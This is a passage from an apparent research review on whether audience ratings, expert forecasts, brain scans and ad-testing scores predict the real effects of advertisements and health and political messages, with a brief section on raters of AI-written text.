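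The new result rules out a hit rate anywhere near 74.5% for advertisements of this kind. Why the index did worse is unclear, because Hartnett and colleagues changed the medium and the type of product as well as the outcome. Shoppers think less about a chocolate bar than about the products in the first study, and Armstrong and colleagues had expected the principles to work best where people think carefully. Errors in the sales figures would also pull the hit rate towards 50%. Still, an advertiser who used the index to choose between two such commercials would have done little better than chance.

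### Larger studies of surveys and brain scans

Lodish and colleagues (1995), in *How TV-Advertising Works*, analysed 389 BehaviorScan experiments, including weight tests and copy tests. For 140 of them, the advertisers, agencies and networks that had sponsored the tests answered questionnaires about the advertising, so the researchers could compare pretest scores with sales. They found no strong relationship between sales effects and standard pretest measures of recall or persuasion.

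Knowledge at Wharton's *How and when advertising works*, an account of Lodish's research, reports that television advertising that worked raised sales by 18% on average, so the pretests had an effect to predict. But the finding has two weaknesses as evidence about choosing between drafts. Many of the experiments varied the amount of advertising and not its content, and a comparison across brands mixes the quality of a commercial with everything else that makes one product easier to sell than another. The ARF avoided the second problem by comparing two commercials for the same brand, but its sample was much smaller.

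Survey questions did better in a later study. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015), with funding from the ARF and corporate sponsors, tested 37 television commercials and had sales data for 26. For those 26 they used advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the amount of advertising rises by 1%. The researchers had 186 people watch the commercials and answer questions about liking, familiarity and intention to buy, and later tested whether they recognised scenes. Some of them also took a reaction-time test of unconscious associations. Smaller groups watched the commercials while the researchers recorded either their brain activity or their eye movements, heart rate, breathing and skin response.

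Together, the survey measures and the recognition test predicted elasticities far better than any of the physiological or brain measures alone. The company a commercial came from explained about 31% of the variation in elasticities, adjusted for the number of variables in the model. Adding the survey measures raised this to about 54%. The researchers then added each of the other methods in turn, and only functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a type of brain scan, significantly improved the prediction.

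| Added to company and survey measures | Variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Reaction-time test | 58% |
| Eye tracking | 50% |
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | 52% |
| Heart rate, breathing and skin response | 38% |
| Brain scans (fMRI) | 86% |

Some of these figures are lower than 54% because the adjustment penalises a model for variables that add little. In the brain scans, the useful signal came from the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards.

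The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks because the model estimates 19 coefficients from only 26 commercials and can fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers would have to test it on new commercials to know how well it predicts. The elasticities are also uncertain because most came from national campaigns. Everybody could see those commercials, so the researchers had to infer the effect from how sales changed with the amount of advertising.

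Although the surveys did well overall, how much viewers liked a commercial had no significant relationship with its elasticity in any of the five models that combined surveys with another method. Commercials whose scenes viewers recognised more often tended to have lower elasticities after controlling for the other measures. A stronger effect on intention to buy went with higher elasticities at some companies and lower ones at another, so a researcher would need to know which pattern applied to a company before using the answers to choose its commercial. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there were so few commercials per company, but there is no sign that better-liked commercials sell more, as the ARF project seemed to show.

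Mars took part in a larger test of physiological measures, which used 100 of its commercials and data linking households' viewing to their purchases. In *What Makes a Television Commercial Sell?*, Bellman, Nenycz-Thiel and colleagues concluded that such measures can help explain why a commercial succeeds but that there is "no silver-bullet measure" of effectiveness. The ARF has since similarly concluded that attention is useful for diagnosing the quality of an exposure but not enough on its own to predict whether an advertisement works.

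### Validation against sales since 2020

Apart from the study by Hartnett and colleagues, most recent evidence comes from companies that sell pretests or use their own. These companies have data that academics lack, but they decide which results to publish.

The most detailed example is *Effectiveness and Efficiency of TV's Brand-Building Power* (Findley, Johnson and colleagues, 2020). One of its authors works for MSW Research, which sells the test it examines, CCPersuasion. Like the ARS test described earlier, CCPersuasion scores an advertisement by how many viewers switch to the advertised brand. Findley and colleagues report that this score explains more than half of the variation in changes in market share within a quarter, and that the score and how heavily the company ran the advertisement together explain 65%.

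| Score (points) | Average change in market share (points) | Share held or rose | Share rose at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | −0.1 | 52% | 4% |
| 3.5–4.9 | +0.1 | 60% | 8% |
| 5.0–6.9 | +0.3 | 68% | 16% |
| 7.0–11.9 | +0.8 | 83% | 34% |
| 12.0–15.9 | +1.8 | 98% | 63% |
| 16.0–20.9 | +2.3 | 100% | 71% |
| 21.0 or more | +5.1 | 100% | 95% |

The relationship is much stronger here than in the study by Lodish and colleagues, who looked for one and did not find it. Part of the reason could be that advertising changes people's choices more easily for some brands than for others, both in a test and in shops. A new or little-known brand, for example, has more people left to win over. The table does not compare two commercials for the same brand, and drafts of one commercial would often fall in the same band or in neighbouring bands, where the outcomes differ much less.

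If the relationship holds within brands, it supports Rossiter and Eagleson's preference for before-and-after measures, and the use of small experiments. It is not evidence about whether viewers can recognise a persuasive commercial when asked.

In 1999, Kantar, another testing firm, published its first comparison of its Link test with sales. Kantar's *Can ad testing really predict sales impact?* (2022) announces new evidence that Link, which includes a score for the likelihood of short-term sales, predicts sales outcomes. Kantar sells Link, so this too is a vendor's evaluation of its own product.

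NCSolutions' vendor study, *See How Mars' AI-Led Digital Strategy is Leveling Up Creative Quality*, covers 30 Mars campaigns on TikTok in 2023 and 2024. Campaigns with an "excellent" score for following the platform's creative advice had a 33% higher return on spending, based on sales that NCSolutions measured. This result seems more favorable to guidelines than the 55% hit rate of the Persuasion Principles Index, but it comes from comparing whole campaigns, which could also differ in brand, budget or timing, whereas Hartnett and colleagues compared matched pairs.

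Mars itself has turned to a different kind of pretest, a tool it built to predict sales from large datasets on consumers' behaviour. Larguinat, who works for Mars, writes in *Mars' ACE* (2023) that the tool predicts sales far better than traditional tests, which ask people what they remember, prefer or expect to buy. The company's account of its own tool is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy, but it is better evidence of what one large advertiser with unusually good sales data came to think of asking people about its commercials.

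## Health campaign studies that measured both ratings and effects

Health agencies have no sales figures to check their pretests against, so their researchers have compared ratings with attitudes, intentions and behaviour, such as attempts to quit smoking. The most favourable results come from studies that compare people who gave different ratings. Fewer studies compare messages with different ratings, and their results are weaker.

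### Whether people who rate a message highly change more

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail corrected the individual-level correlation between ratings and attitude for random error in people's answers, which raised it to .41. If both sets of answers had a reliability of .8, the uncorrected figure would have been .33. The correlation also seemed to depend on features of the studies, but which features mattered changed with the method of analysis. Dillard, Weber and Vail left open whether the ratings were biased and whether a high rating leads to persuasion or follows from it.

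In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) analysed five studies. Two were surveys about frightening messages, with 202 and 204 people, two were studies of 13 public service announcements, with 140 and 237 people, and one was an experiment with 119 people and two announcements. For the surveys, they used structural equation models, which test how well an assumed set of causes reproduces the correlations in the data. Models in which ratings influenced persuasion fit the data better than models in which persuasion influenced ratings, and the results of the other three studies were consistent with this.

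In the two surveys, however, people answered all the questions at one time. One explanation can fit such data better than another even if both are wrong, for example if people who already want to quit smoking both rate anti-smoking messages highly and dislike cigarettes. *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs* (Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues, 2022) used data collected over time from the evaluation of The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) campaign against youth tobacco use. In these data, ratings predicted later beliefs, and beliefs also predicted later ratings.

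A causal link from ratings to persuasion would support pretests better than a correlation alone. With such a link, a message that improved people's opinion of it would also persuade them more, unless it reduced persuasion as much in some other way. For example, an anti-smoking film could impress smokers but also make them want a cigarette.

Studies that follow people over time have found smaller correlations. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer combined six such studies of tobacco education messages and found that ratings correlated at .26 with intentions to quit and at .20 with quitting behaviour. Ratings therefore account for about 7% of the variation between people in intentions and 4% in behaviour. These outcomes are harder to predict than an attitude reported a minute after the rating, but the unit of analysis is still the person.

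The same is true of the individual studies that health researchers cite in favour of pretests. In *Perceived Effectiveness of Cessation Advertisements*, Davis, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2013) surveyed smokers online and found that those who rated television advertisements as more effective had stronger intentions to quit in a later survey. They concluded that campaigns should use ratings to pretest advertisements. In 2017, Davis and others reported a similar link between smokers' ratings of advertisements from the American campaign Tips From Former Smokers and their attempts to quit.

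In 2014, Brennan, Durkin, Wakefield and Kashima came closer to comparing messages. They showed each smoker one of two anti-smoking messages and recorded later changes in intentions and smoking. But as O'Keefe points out, they merged the two groups for their analysis. Comparing the groups could have shown whether the higher-rated message also changed more smokers, though only for one pair of messages.

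People's ratings of messages do not always predict the messages' effects. *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* reports a randomized trial in which young adults rated the messages favourably, but the messages did not change their beliefs about vaping or its harms. Participants who gave higher ratings did not have weaker intentions to vape than those who gave lower ratings. They were more concerned about nicotine addiction, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

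### O'Keefe's count of message pairs

O'Keefe's 2018 review covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both persuasiveness ratings and measured effects. The message rated more persuasive had the larger effect in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe reported as not significantly different from chance.

A binomial test, which treats the 151 pairs as coin tosses, gives a borderline result. A rate of 58% means 87 or 88 hits, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time for 87 hits and 5% for 88. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 66%, so ratings might do no better than chance, or they might identify the better message two times in three, which would correspond to a message-level correlation of nearly .5.

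The real uncertainty is probably larger, because pairs of messages from the same study are not independent. If a study compares messages A, B and C, and C happens to get an unsympathetic group of readers, that affects two of the three pairs, A–C and B–C.

Some of the misses must come from errors in the measured effects, not the ratings, because versions of a message usually differ little in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* cites 206 effect sizes from earlier meta-analyses, with a median correlation of .11, which is a gap of about 0.22 standard deviations between two versions of a message. If the gap is that large and 50 people read each version, an experiment will identify the better one 87% of the time. With that accuracy, an observed hit rate of 58% means that ratings pick the truly better message 61% of the time. If the true gap is half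 as large, the figure rises to 69%.

Noise probably makes the ratings look less accurate than they are, but it would have to be severe to make a very good predictor look this poor. Some correct predictions may also have been luck in cases where the same people supplied both the ratings and the outcomes.

Ratings predicted effects less well in O'Keefe's other summary, which compared the messages' order by rating with their order by effect in each of 35 studies. The average rank correlation was −.053, whereas a hit rate of 58% would normally correspond to about .25.

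The two figures can differ because counting pairs gives more weight to studies with many messages. In an invented example, one study compares ten messages, which makes 45 pairs, and 30 of those are hits. Twenty other studies compare two messages each, and nine of those 20 pairs are hits. The overall hit rate is 39 of 65 pairs, or 60%. But a study with two messages can only have a rank correlation of 1 or −1, and 11 of the 21 studies have −1, so the average correlation across studies is about −.08 by one common formula.

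Small studies also make such an average unstable. If all 35 studies had compared only two messages, the average's margin of error would have been about ±.33. Both of O'Keefe's summaries are therefore compatible with ratings that help a little, but neither gives a campaign much reason to rely on ratings.

### The replies to O'Keefe

Three short replies appeared in the *Journal of Communication* later in 2018. Noar, Barker and Yzer pointed out that the studies differ widely in their designs and in which judgments count as ratings. Researchers have used the term "perceived message effectiveness" for judgments of credibility, likability, strength of argument and personal relevance, among other things. A poor average across such different scales could hide a good one. If half of the pairs had come from a scale with a hit rate of 66% and the other half from one that did no better than chance, the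 overall rate would have been 58%.

O'Keefe argues that anyone who recommends a particular scale has to show that it ranks messages correctly. The two sides are compatible, because the variety of scales is a good reason to test the most promising ones on many pairs of messages, but it is not evidence that any of them works.

*Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* (Davis and Duke, 2018) cites the success of actual campaigns in support of ratings. For example, the FDA commonly uses ratings when it develops advertisements for The Real Cost, and evaluations suggest that the campaign has reduced the number of young people who start smoking. But these evaluations compare exposure to the campaign with less exposure or none. If all of the drafts would have worked, the FDA could have chosen among them at random and still had a successful campaign. To learn whether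 ratings improved the choice, it would also have to test some drafts that received low ratings.

O'Keefe lists this reply among the works that mistakenly draw conclusions about messages from correlations between people's scores. That criticism is correct, and the success of campaigns does not make the argument valid.

Cappella argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* makes a similar case and sets out a procedure for testing messages with ratings of their effectiveness and of the strength of their arguments. The dispute is about validity, since few people doubt that ratings are efficient or that a message's average rating stabilizes once enough people have judged it. Agreement between two groups of raters doesn't establish validity, because both groups may make the same mistakes.

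Cappella's better evidence comes from Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz's study, in which smokers each watched four of 100 anti-smoking advertisements. The study used each advertisement's average rating from the group, rather than each smoker's own ratings, and these averages predicted intentions to quit. Because each smoker saw a random selection, those who were keen to quit should not have seen better-rated advertisements more often. O'Keefe is right that the study cannot rank single advertisements, but it does compare sets of messages, so it is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation between people's own answers.

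### Randomized trials of vaping advertisements

Since this exchange, researchers have run several trials that randomized what people watched and measured both ratings and effects. In *Evaluating the Actual and Perceived Effectiveness of E-Cigarette Prevention Advertisements among Adolescents* (2020), Noar, Rohde and colleagues assigned 543 Americans aged 13 to 17 to watch two Real Cost advertisements against vaping or two videos from the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. The advertisements were scripted scenes with teenagers, and the Mayo Clinic videos were news-style items in which researchers discussed the harms of vaping.

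The teenagers rated what they had seen and then answered questions about vaping. Those who saw the Real Cost advertisements gave higher ratings, believed more strongly that vaping was harmful, and had more negative attitudes towards it and weaker intentions to vape. Noar, Rohde and colleagues point out that somebody who chose messages by their ratings would have chosen the more effective ones.

This was only one choice, though, and random guessing would have been right half the time. It was also an easy choice, because the researchers had picked the Mayo Clinic videos expecting them to do worse, as they were informational and not aimed at the young. By chance, 35% of the teenagers who watched the Mayo Clinic videos currently vaped, compared with 29% of the others, which would tend to raise the Mayo Clinic group's average intention to vape whatever they watched.

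Like the smokers in the study by Baig and colleagues, the teenagers answered one scale about the message and another about its effect on the viewer. The second scale was more closely related to all three outcomes, and Noar, Rohde and colleagues recommend it to designers who have to choose between the two. But that comparison was between people, and both scales favoured the same set of videos, so the trial could not show that either was better for choosing messages.

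*Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* (Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial of 1,514 teenagers who were open to vaping, about two-thirds of whom had vaped in the past month. One group watched three Real Cost advertisements about harm to health, such as lung damage, and another watched three about addiction. The control group watched neutral videos in which a narrator read out text about subjects such as how manufacturers make vaping devices. Participants watched their group's three videos at each of three weekly visits, and 91% returned for a fourth visit. The main outcome was susceptibility to vaping, scored from 1 to 4 using questions such as whether the teenager might vape in the next year.

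At the fourth visit, susceptibility averaged 2.18 in the two advertisement groups combined and 2.36 in the control group. At the first visit, the teenagers had rated the advertisements higher than the control videos. Ratings taken after one viewing therefore predicted which material would be more effective three weeks later, which is a stricter test than measuring ratings and effects in the same session. But campaign designers seldom need a pretest to know that a professional advertisement will discourage vaping more than a neutral description of how the devices are made.

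Campaigns need to choose between themes such as health and addiction. The teenagers rated the health advertisements higher, and at the first visit those who had watched them were 0.14 points less susceptible to vaping than those who had watched the addiction advertisements. The difference fell to 0.09 points a week later and to 0.05 points by the fourth visit, when the 95% confidence interval ran from an advantage of 0.17 points for the health advertisements to an advantage of 0.07 points for the addiction ones.

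The table gives the differences from both trials in standard deviations. In each row, the material named first had both better ratings and a better outcome.

| Comparison | Ratings of the message | Ratings of its effect on the viewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Cost advertisements and Mayo Clinic videos | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 (intention to vape) |
| Real Cost advertisements and neutral videos | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.17 (susceptibility after three weeks) |
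| Health advertisements and addiction advertisements | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.05 (susceptibility after three weeks, not significant) |

The differences in outcomes were between about a fifth and a half as large as the differences in ratings. If that is typical, two drafts with slightly different ratings will have almost the same effect, and it will be very hard to test which is better. A trial would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and this trial had about 500 per group.

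A later analysis of the trial reported that ratings of the effect on the viewer "fully mediated" the advertisements' impact, meaning that the difference between the advertisements and the neutral videos disappeared once the researchers accounted for the ratings. The calculation multiplies how much the advertisements raised ratings by how strongly ratings were associated with lower susceptibility among teenagers in the same group. That association is between individuals, so it could have arisen because teenagers who were already wary of vaping gave higher ratings. The analysis adjusted for demographics and previous exposure to the advertisements, but not for how open the teenagers initially were to vaping.

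*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites this analysis as evidence against O'Keefe's side of the debate, to justify measuring the persuasiveness of advertisements by ratings. The analysis is weak evidence for this. The researchers who ran it acknowledged that they treated each group's three videos as a unit and could not examine single messages, and that the same teenagers supplied both the ratings and the outcomes.

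### Smokers' predictions, brain scans and calls to a quitline

In one study, ratings seem to have put whole campaigns in the wrong order. Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From neural responses to population behavior*, scanned the brains of heavy smokers while they watched ten television advertisements from three campaigns promoting 1-800-QUIT-NOW, a telephone line for quitting smoking. According to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*, the 31 smokers all strongly wanted to quit, and none of the campaigns had aired yet.

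After the scan, the smokers ranked the advertisements from most to least effective and from most to least favourite. They also rated each one on ten statements, such as "This ad motivates me to quit". Across the ten advertisements, the average rankings for effectiveness and liking correlated at .94, and the ten-statement scale correlated at .93 and .95 with the two rankings. Judged persuasiveness and liking were almost interchangeable for these advertisements, although they correlated at only .49 in the fundraising experiment by Caffier and colleagues. The correlations here were so high partly because averaging over many people removes most individual differences in taste.

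Falk and colleagues compared the number of calls to the quitline in the months before and after each campaign's launch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Small "Neural Focus Groups" Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success* reports increases of 2.8 to 32 times the earlier month. Campaign C produced the largest increase, then B, then A, the opposite of what the smokers had predicted. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier research had linked to changes in behaviour after persuasion, predicted the correct order.

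With only three campaigns, this could easily be luck. Three campaigns have six possible orders, so a useless measure would produce the correct order one time in six and the exact reverse equally often. Scanning more smokers would show more precisely how smokers respond to these three campaigns, but it would not add more campaigns. Falk and colleagues also checked other parts of the brain, including areas for vision and movement, and these did not produce the correct order. That makes it less likely that campaign C simply excited the whole brain more, but it does not rule out luck.

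The calls were not a randomized test either. Each region saw only one campaign, so Campaign C could have done best because its region had more smokers who were ready to call, or because it had more airtime. A large multiple can also reflect a small number of calls in the month before. The study suggests that several ratings can agree closely and all be wrong, but it cannot show how often that happens.

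A later study of a much larger campaign, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, found more support for ratings. It measured responses to anti-smoking messages in 400,000 emails. Brain activity improved on predictions from people's own reports but did not replace them, and combining the two explained up to 65% of the variation in responses. Brain activity predicted responses to images that made strong negative arguments against smoking, but not to neutral images with a similar composition. The 65% figure comes from the best of the combined models, so it probably overstates how well the method would predict responses to new messages.

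## Predictions by professionals and the public checked against randomized trials

Pretests usually ask people for their own opinion of a message. Researchers can instead ask people to forecast how it will affect others, then run an experiment to check the forecasts. A forecast is closer to what a campaign needs to know, because a reader who is unmoved by a message can still expect it to persuade someone else. Researchers can also test the forecasts of professionals, who choose messages for a living and might be expected to do it well.

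### Political campaigners and marketers

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, used a survey experiment to measure the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues. The experiment had 67,215 observations, each for one person and one message. They also collected 22,763 predictions of the effects from 1,524 political practitioners and 63,442 from 21,247 members of the public.

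Practitioners and members of the public both predicted barely better than chance. The same was true of practitioners who had long experience or considered themselves experts on the issue. Members of the public overestimated the messages' effects. Once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than the public.

The practitioners were probably a little better at predicting than their scores suggest, because the measured effects were noisy. Each message had about 390 observations. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier examples, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect forecaster would have had a hit rate of only about 69%. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 60% would have scored about 55%. But noise cannot explain why experience made no difference.

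Marketers have done no better at predicting sales. In *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements* (Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016), marketers around the world predicted which television advertisements had been more effective at selling, and were right no more often than chance. *How's Your Judgement?* (Hartnett and Kennedy, 2017), a summary of a conference talk, gives figures for what seems to be the same research. About 700 decision-makers at a global consumer goods company and its agencies made some 2,200 predictions, of which 51% were correct. The 95% confidence interval would be 49% to 53% if the predictions were independent, but it should be somewhat wider because many people presumably judged the same advertisements.

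Knowing the product category and working in marketing or consumer research improved predictions slightly, but years in the job and responsibility for approving advertisements did not. One likely reason is that the job provides little feedback. A campaign manager learns who won the election and a brand manager learns the quarter's sales, but neither learns what a rejected draft would have achieved. Hartnett and Kennedy advise marketers to write down their predictions, test them and keep a record. The advice is sensible, but their survey did not test whether following it improves forecasts.

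### Predicting the size of an effect and predicting the best message

Forecasts were more informative in an experiment on work and pay. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and other people to forecast how 15 treatments would affect performance on a task that required effort. Some treatments changed participants' pay per unit of work, and others used psychological motives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results.

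The task was probably easier than choosing between political messages, because most people would guess that higher pay produces more effort and so get part of the ranking right. Few such rules exist for comparing two competent appeals on the same issue. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), concludes that it is difficult to predict which campaign advertisements will persuade, even though their effects differ enough for a campaign to gain from testing them.

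Even in DellaVigna and Pope's study, where experts as a group came closer than non-experts to the actual results, they were no better at ranking the treatments. An expert can have a better sense of how large effects usually are without knowing which one will be largest. Suppose two messages have true effects of 3 and 2 points. Someone who forecasts 2 and 3 points is off by only one point on each but picks the weaker message, while someone who forecasts 12 and 8 is much further off but picks the stronger one.

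Forecasts about health messages have also been partly right. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. With seven messages and two audiences, there were only 14 effects to predict, so this is a much smaller test of ranking than the one by Broockman and colleagues.

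People can also underestimate how persuasive a text will be. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, had people judge 1,350 news articles and chose 60 about climate change that seemed most likely to persuade sceptics. Another 795 people then forecast, on a scale from −10 to +10, how these articles would affect readers with different views. Each article received about 30 forecasts, divided equally between climate advocates, moderates and sceptics. Advocates expected no change among sceptical readers, and sceptics expected the articles to backfire.

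The researchers then recruited 1,000 American sceptics and randomly assigned two-thirds of them to read one of the 60 articles and the rest to read something unrelated. The articles increased concern about climate change by more than 0.2 standard deviations, but on average they did not change support for climate policies, intentions to act or donations. The sceptics' forecasts of how other sceptics would react were no more accurate than anyone else's, so campaigns may not get better predictions by recruiting raters from the target audience.

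A campaign that believed these forecasts would not have tried to persuade sceptics. But the experiment is weak evidence on whether the forecasts ranked the articles correctly, because only about 11 people read each one. It also included no articles with low forecasts, so it does not show whether the selected articles were more persuasive than the others.

Forecasters can also differ in how readily they expect success. In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) studied predictions about ways to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. Academics were better at recognising the interventions that would fail (specificity), and practitioners at recognising those that would work (sensitivity). Optimism alone can produce this pattern, because someone who predicts that everything will work identifies every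 success and no failures, even if they cannot tell a good intervention from a bad one.

### Choosing between very strong and very weak arguments

The most favourable evidence comes from a British study that collected judgments of persuasiveness rather than forecasts. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) showed people pairs of political arguments and asked which was more persuasive. The 336 arguments covered 12 issues, with 14 for and 14 against each proposal. The researchers used the answers to estimate the strength of every argument.

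Eight months later, they tested these estimates on 6,600 new people. On each issue, one group read two or three of the strongest arguments in favour and two or three of the weakest against. Another group read the weakest in favour and the strongest against. Everyone then said whether they were for the policy, against it, or not sure.

On all 12 issues, support was higher in the group given the strong arguments in favour, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was 19 percentage points, on a sugar tax. The differences tended to be larger on issues where the first study had found a wider gap between strong and weak arguments. The reported test statistic implies a correlation of about .8 across the 12 issues. Different people judged the arguments and reported their attitudes, so sympathetic readers could not have inflated both measures.

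This is good evidence that people's combined judgments contain information about persuasion. But Blumenau and Lauderdale made the differences as large as they could, much as the ARF did by pretesting only commercials with clearly different sales. If the strength of arguments follows a bell curve, the three strongest of 14 are on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the three weakest, while two arguments picked at random differ by about 1.1. The groups also read different arguments on both sides of the issue, so the 19-point difference on the sugar tax, the issue with the largest effect, is about 4 points for each of the five or so arguments that changed.

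Ratings were much less useful for improving on a competent message. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages in randomized experiments. All four increased intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message across three studies. An appeal to reciprocity had looked promising in an earlier experiment but had no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. They suggest that the earlier result was a false positive or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

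### What averaging forecasts can correct

Blumenau and Lauderdale combined many people's judgments, which can be more accurate than individual ones. DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but that doesn't guarantee that the average will beat 96% of them. This result suggests that many of the experts' errors were in different directions and cancelled out.

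How much averaging improves the choice of message depends on which errors people share. Suppose that each forecast is the message's true effect plus two errors. One is particular to the forecaster, who might have misread the text or been in a bad mood. The other is common to all forecasters, who might overrate any message with a moving story. If true effects have a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of *S* and the individual error a variance of *I*, and all three are independent, the average of *k* forecasts correlates with the true effects at

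*r* = 1/√(1 + *S* + *I*/*k*)

Adding forecasters reduces only the last term. In every row of the next table, the two error variances add up to 15, so a single forecaster has a correlation of .25 and a hit rate of 58%.

| Shared error (*S*) | Individual error (*I*) | Correlation between two forecasters | Hit rate, 1 forecaster | Hit rate, average of 10 | Hit rate, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
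| 0 | 15 | .06 | 58% | 72% | 88% |
| 3 | 12 | .25 | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| 10 | 5 | .69 | 58% | 60% | 60% |

A panel of 100 people who make unrelated mistakes is very accurate, even though each member is only slightly better than a coin toss. If two-thirds of the error is shared, the panel is hardly better than one person. Members of a panel with shared errors agree with each other far more, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the worse panel. Overestimating every message's persuasiveness by the same amount is also a shared error, but it doesn't affect the hit rate because it leaves the ranking of the messages unchanged.

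The political practitioners' predictions seem to have agreed very little, according to Stafford's account of an interview with Broockman in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. This makes a strong shared bias unlikely. The disagreement would fit the first row of the table, where averaging helps most, but it would also fit people who were simply guessing, and averaging their guesses would not make them informative. Scoring the averages as well as the individuals would show which explanation is right.

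In advertising, *Persuasion Principles Index* (2016), a companion article to Armstrong and colleagues' study of the index, recommends combining the predictions of three experts or, better still, checking advertisements against the principles. Given the errors in the table, a panel of three would have a hit rate of 59% to 63%. That is a worthwhile gain over a single expert, but the panel would still choose the worse advertisement more than a third of the time.

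### Raters of AI-written text

Political practitioners and marketers could barely tell which of two messages would persuade more, even with the kinds of message they produce themselves. This is a reason not to assume that professional raters can do so with AI-written texts. Averaging the ratings of a large panel is more promising, especially for separating very good texts from very bad ones, but researchers would have to check those averages against measured effects.

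The forecasters judged messages written by people, and AI-written messages may vary in persuasiveness more or less than those did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an average difference in persuasiveness between AI and human messages of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). An experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so a rater probably wouldn't notice it.

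But the results varied a lot between studies, and about three-quarters of that variation seems to reflect real differences rather than chance. Some comparisons are therefore much easier to predict than the average suggests, such as the earlier one between AI systems and champion debaters. AI-written texts can also differ more from one another than campaign advertisements do, as they did in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

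Raters of AI text may also share errors that people forecasting the effects of human-written messages do not, such as a preference for one model's polished style. Adding more raters would not correct these errors.

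## Experiments on why ratings and effects come apart

Random error in measured effects makes ratings look less accurate than they are, but it doesn't explain mistakes that most raters share. Researchers have suggested that people rate messages by how much they already agree with them, that rating questions are unclear, and that people are poor judges of what influences them. Polished writing may also raise a message's ratings more than its effect, although there is little evidence for this.

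### People who already agree

O'Keefe suggests that a rating may reflect the rater more than the message. Suppose one smoker has already set a date to quit and another doesn't want to. The first will probably find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, and the second may find them stupid. Six months later, the first has tried to quit and the second hasn't. Their ratings would have predicted this even if the advertisements had influenced neither of them.

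If this is right, ratings should depend on what people thought or did before they saw the message. O'Keefe cites many studies in which they did, including these:

| Messages | Who rated them as more effective |
|---|---|
| Anti-smoking messages | Smokers who already thought more favourably about quitting |
| Picture warnings about smoking | Occasional smokers, compared with daily smokers |
| Posts promoting condoms | People who already had more favourable attitudes to condoms |
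| Safer-sex announcements | People who used condoms more consistently |
| Messages promoting the HPV vaccine | People who had already had the vaccine |
| Messages promoting HIV tests | People tested in the past year, compared with people never tested |
| Beer advertisements | People who drank more often |

The findings on vaccination and HIV tests are especially useful because the messages could not have caused vaccinations or tests that happened before anyone saw them. The results for the beer advertisements make it less likely that health-conscious people give higher ratings to everything.

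Prior agreement could produce correlations as large as those in real studies. If readiness to quit correlated at .5 with ratings and at .5 with later attempts to quit, ratings and attempts would correlate at .25 (.5 × .5) even if the messages had no effect. The tobacco studies that followed people over time found similar correlations.

But prior agreement changes the ranking of messages only if it raises some messages' ratings more than others'. In the invented example below, advertisement A repeats reasons that people trying to quit already accept, and advertisement B gives committed smokers a reason they had not considered.

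| | Rating by smokers ready to quit | Rating by committed smokers | Average if 70% are ready | Average if 30% are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Advertisement B | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

A panel made up mostly of people ready to quit would choose A, but if those people would quit anyway, the campaign should choose B.

In the study of 100 anti-smoking advertisements, the group's average ratings predicted smokers' intentions to quit. Prior agreement cannot explain this result either, because the advertisements each smoker saw were chosen at random.

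O'Keefe treats readiness as a possible explanation. He suggests that if it is right, campaigns could use ratings to learn which kinds of people are open to change and decide whom to target.

### What the question asks people to judge

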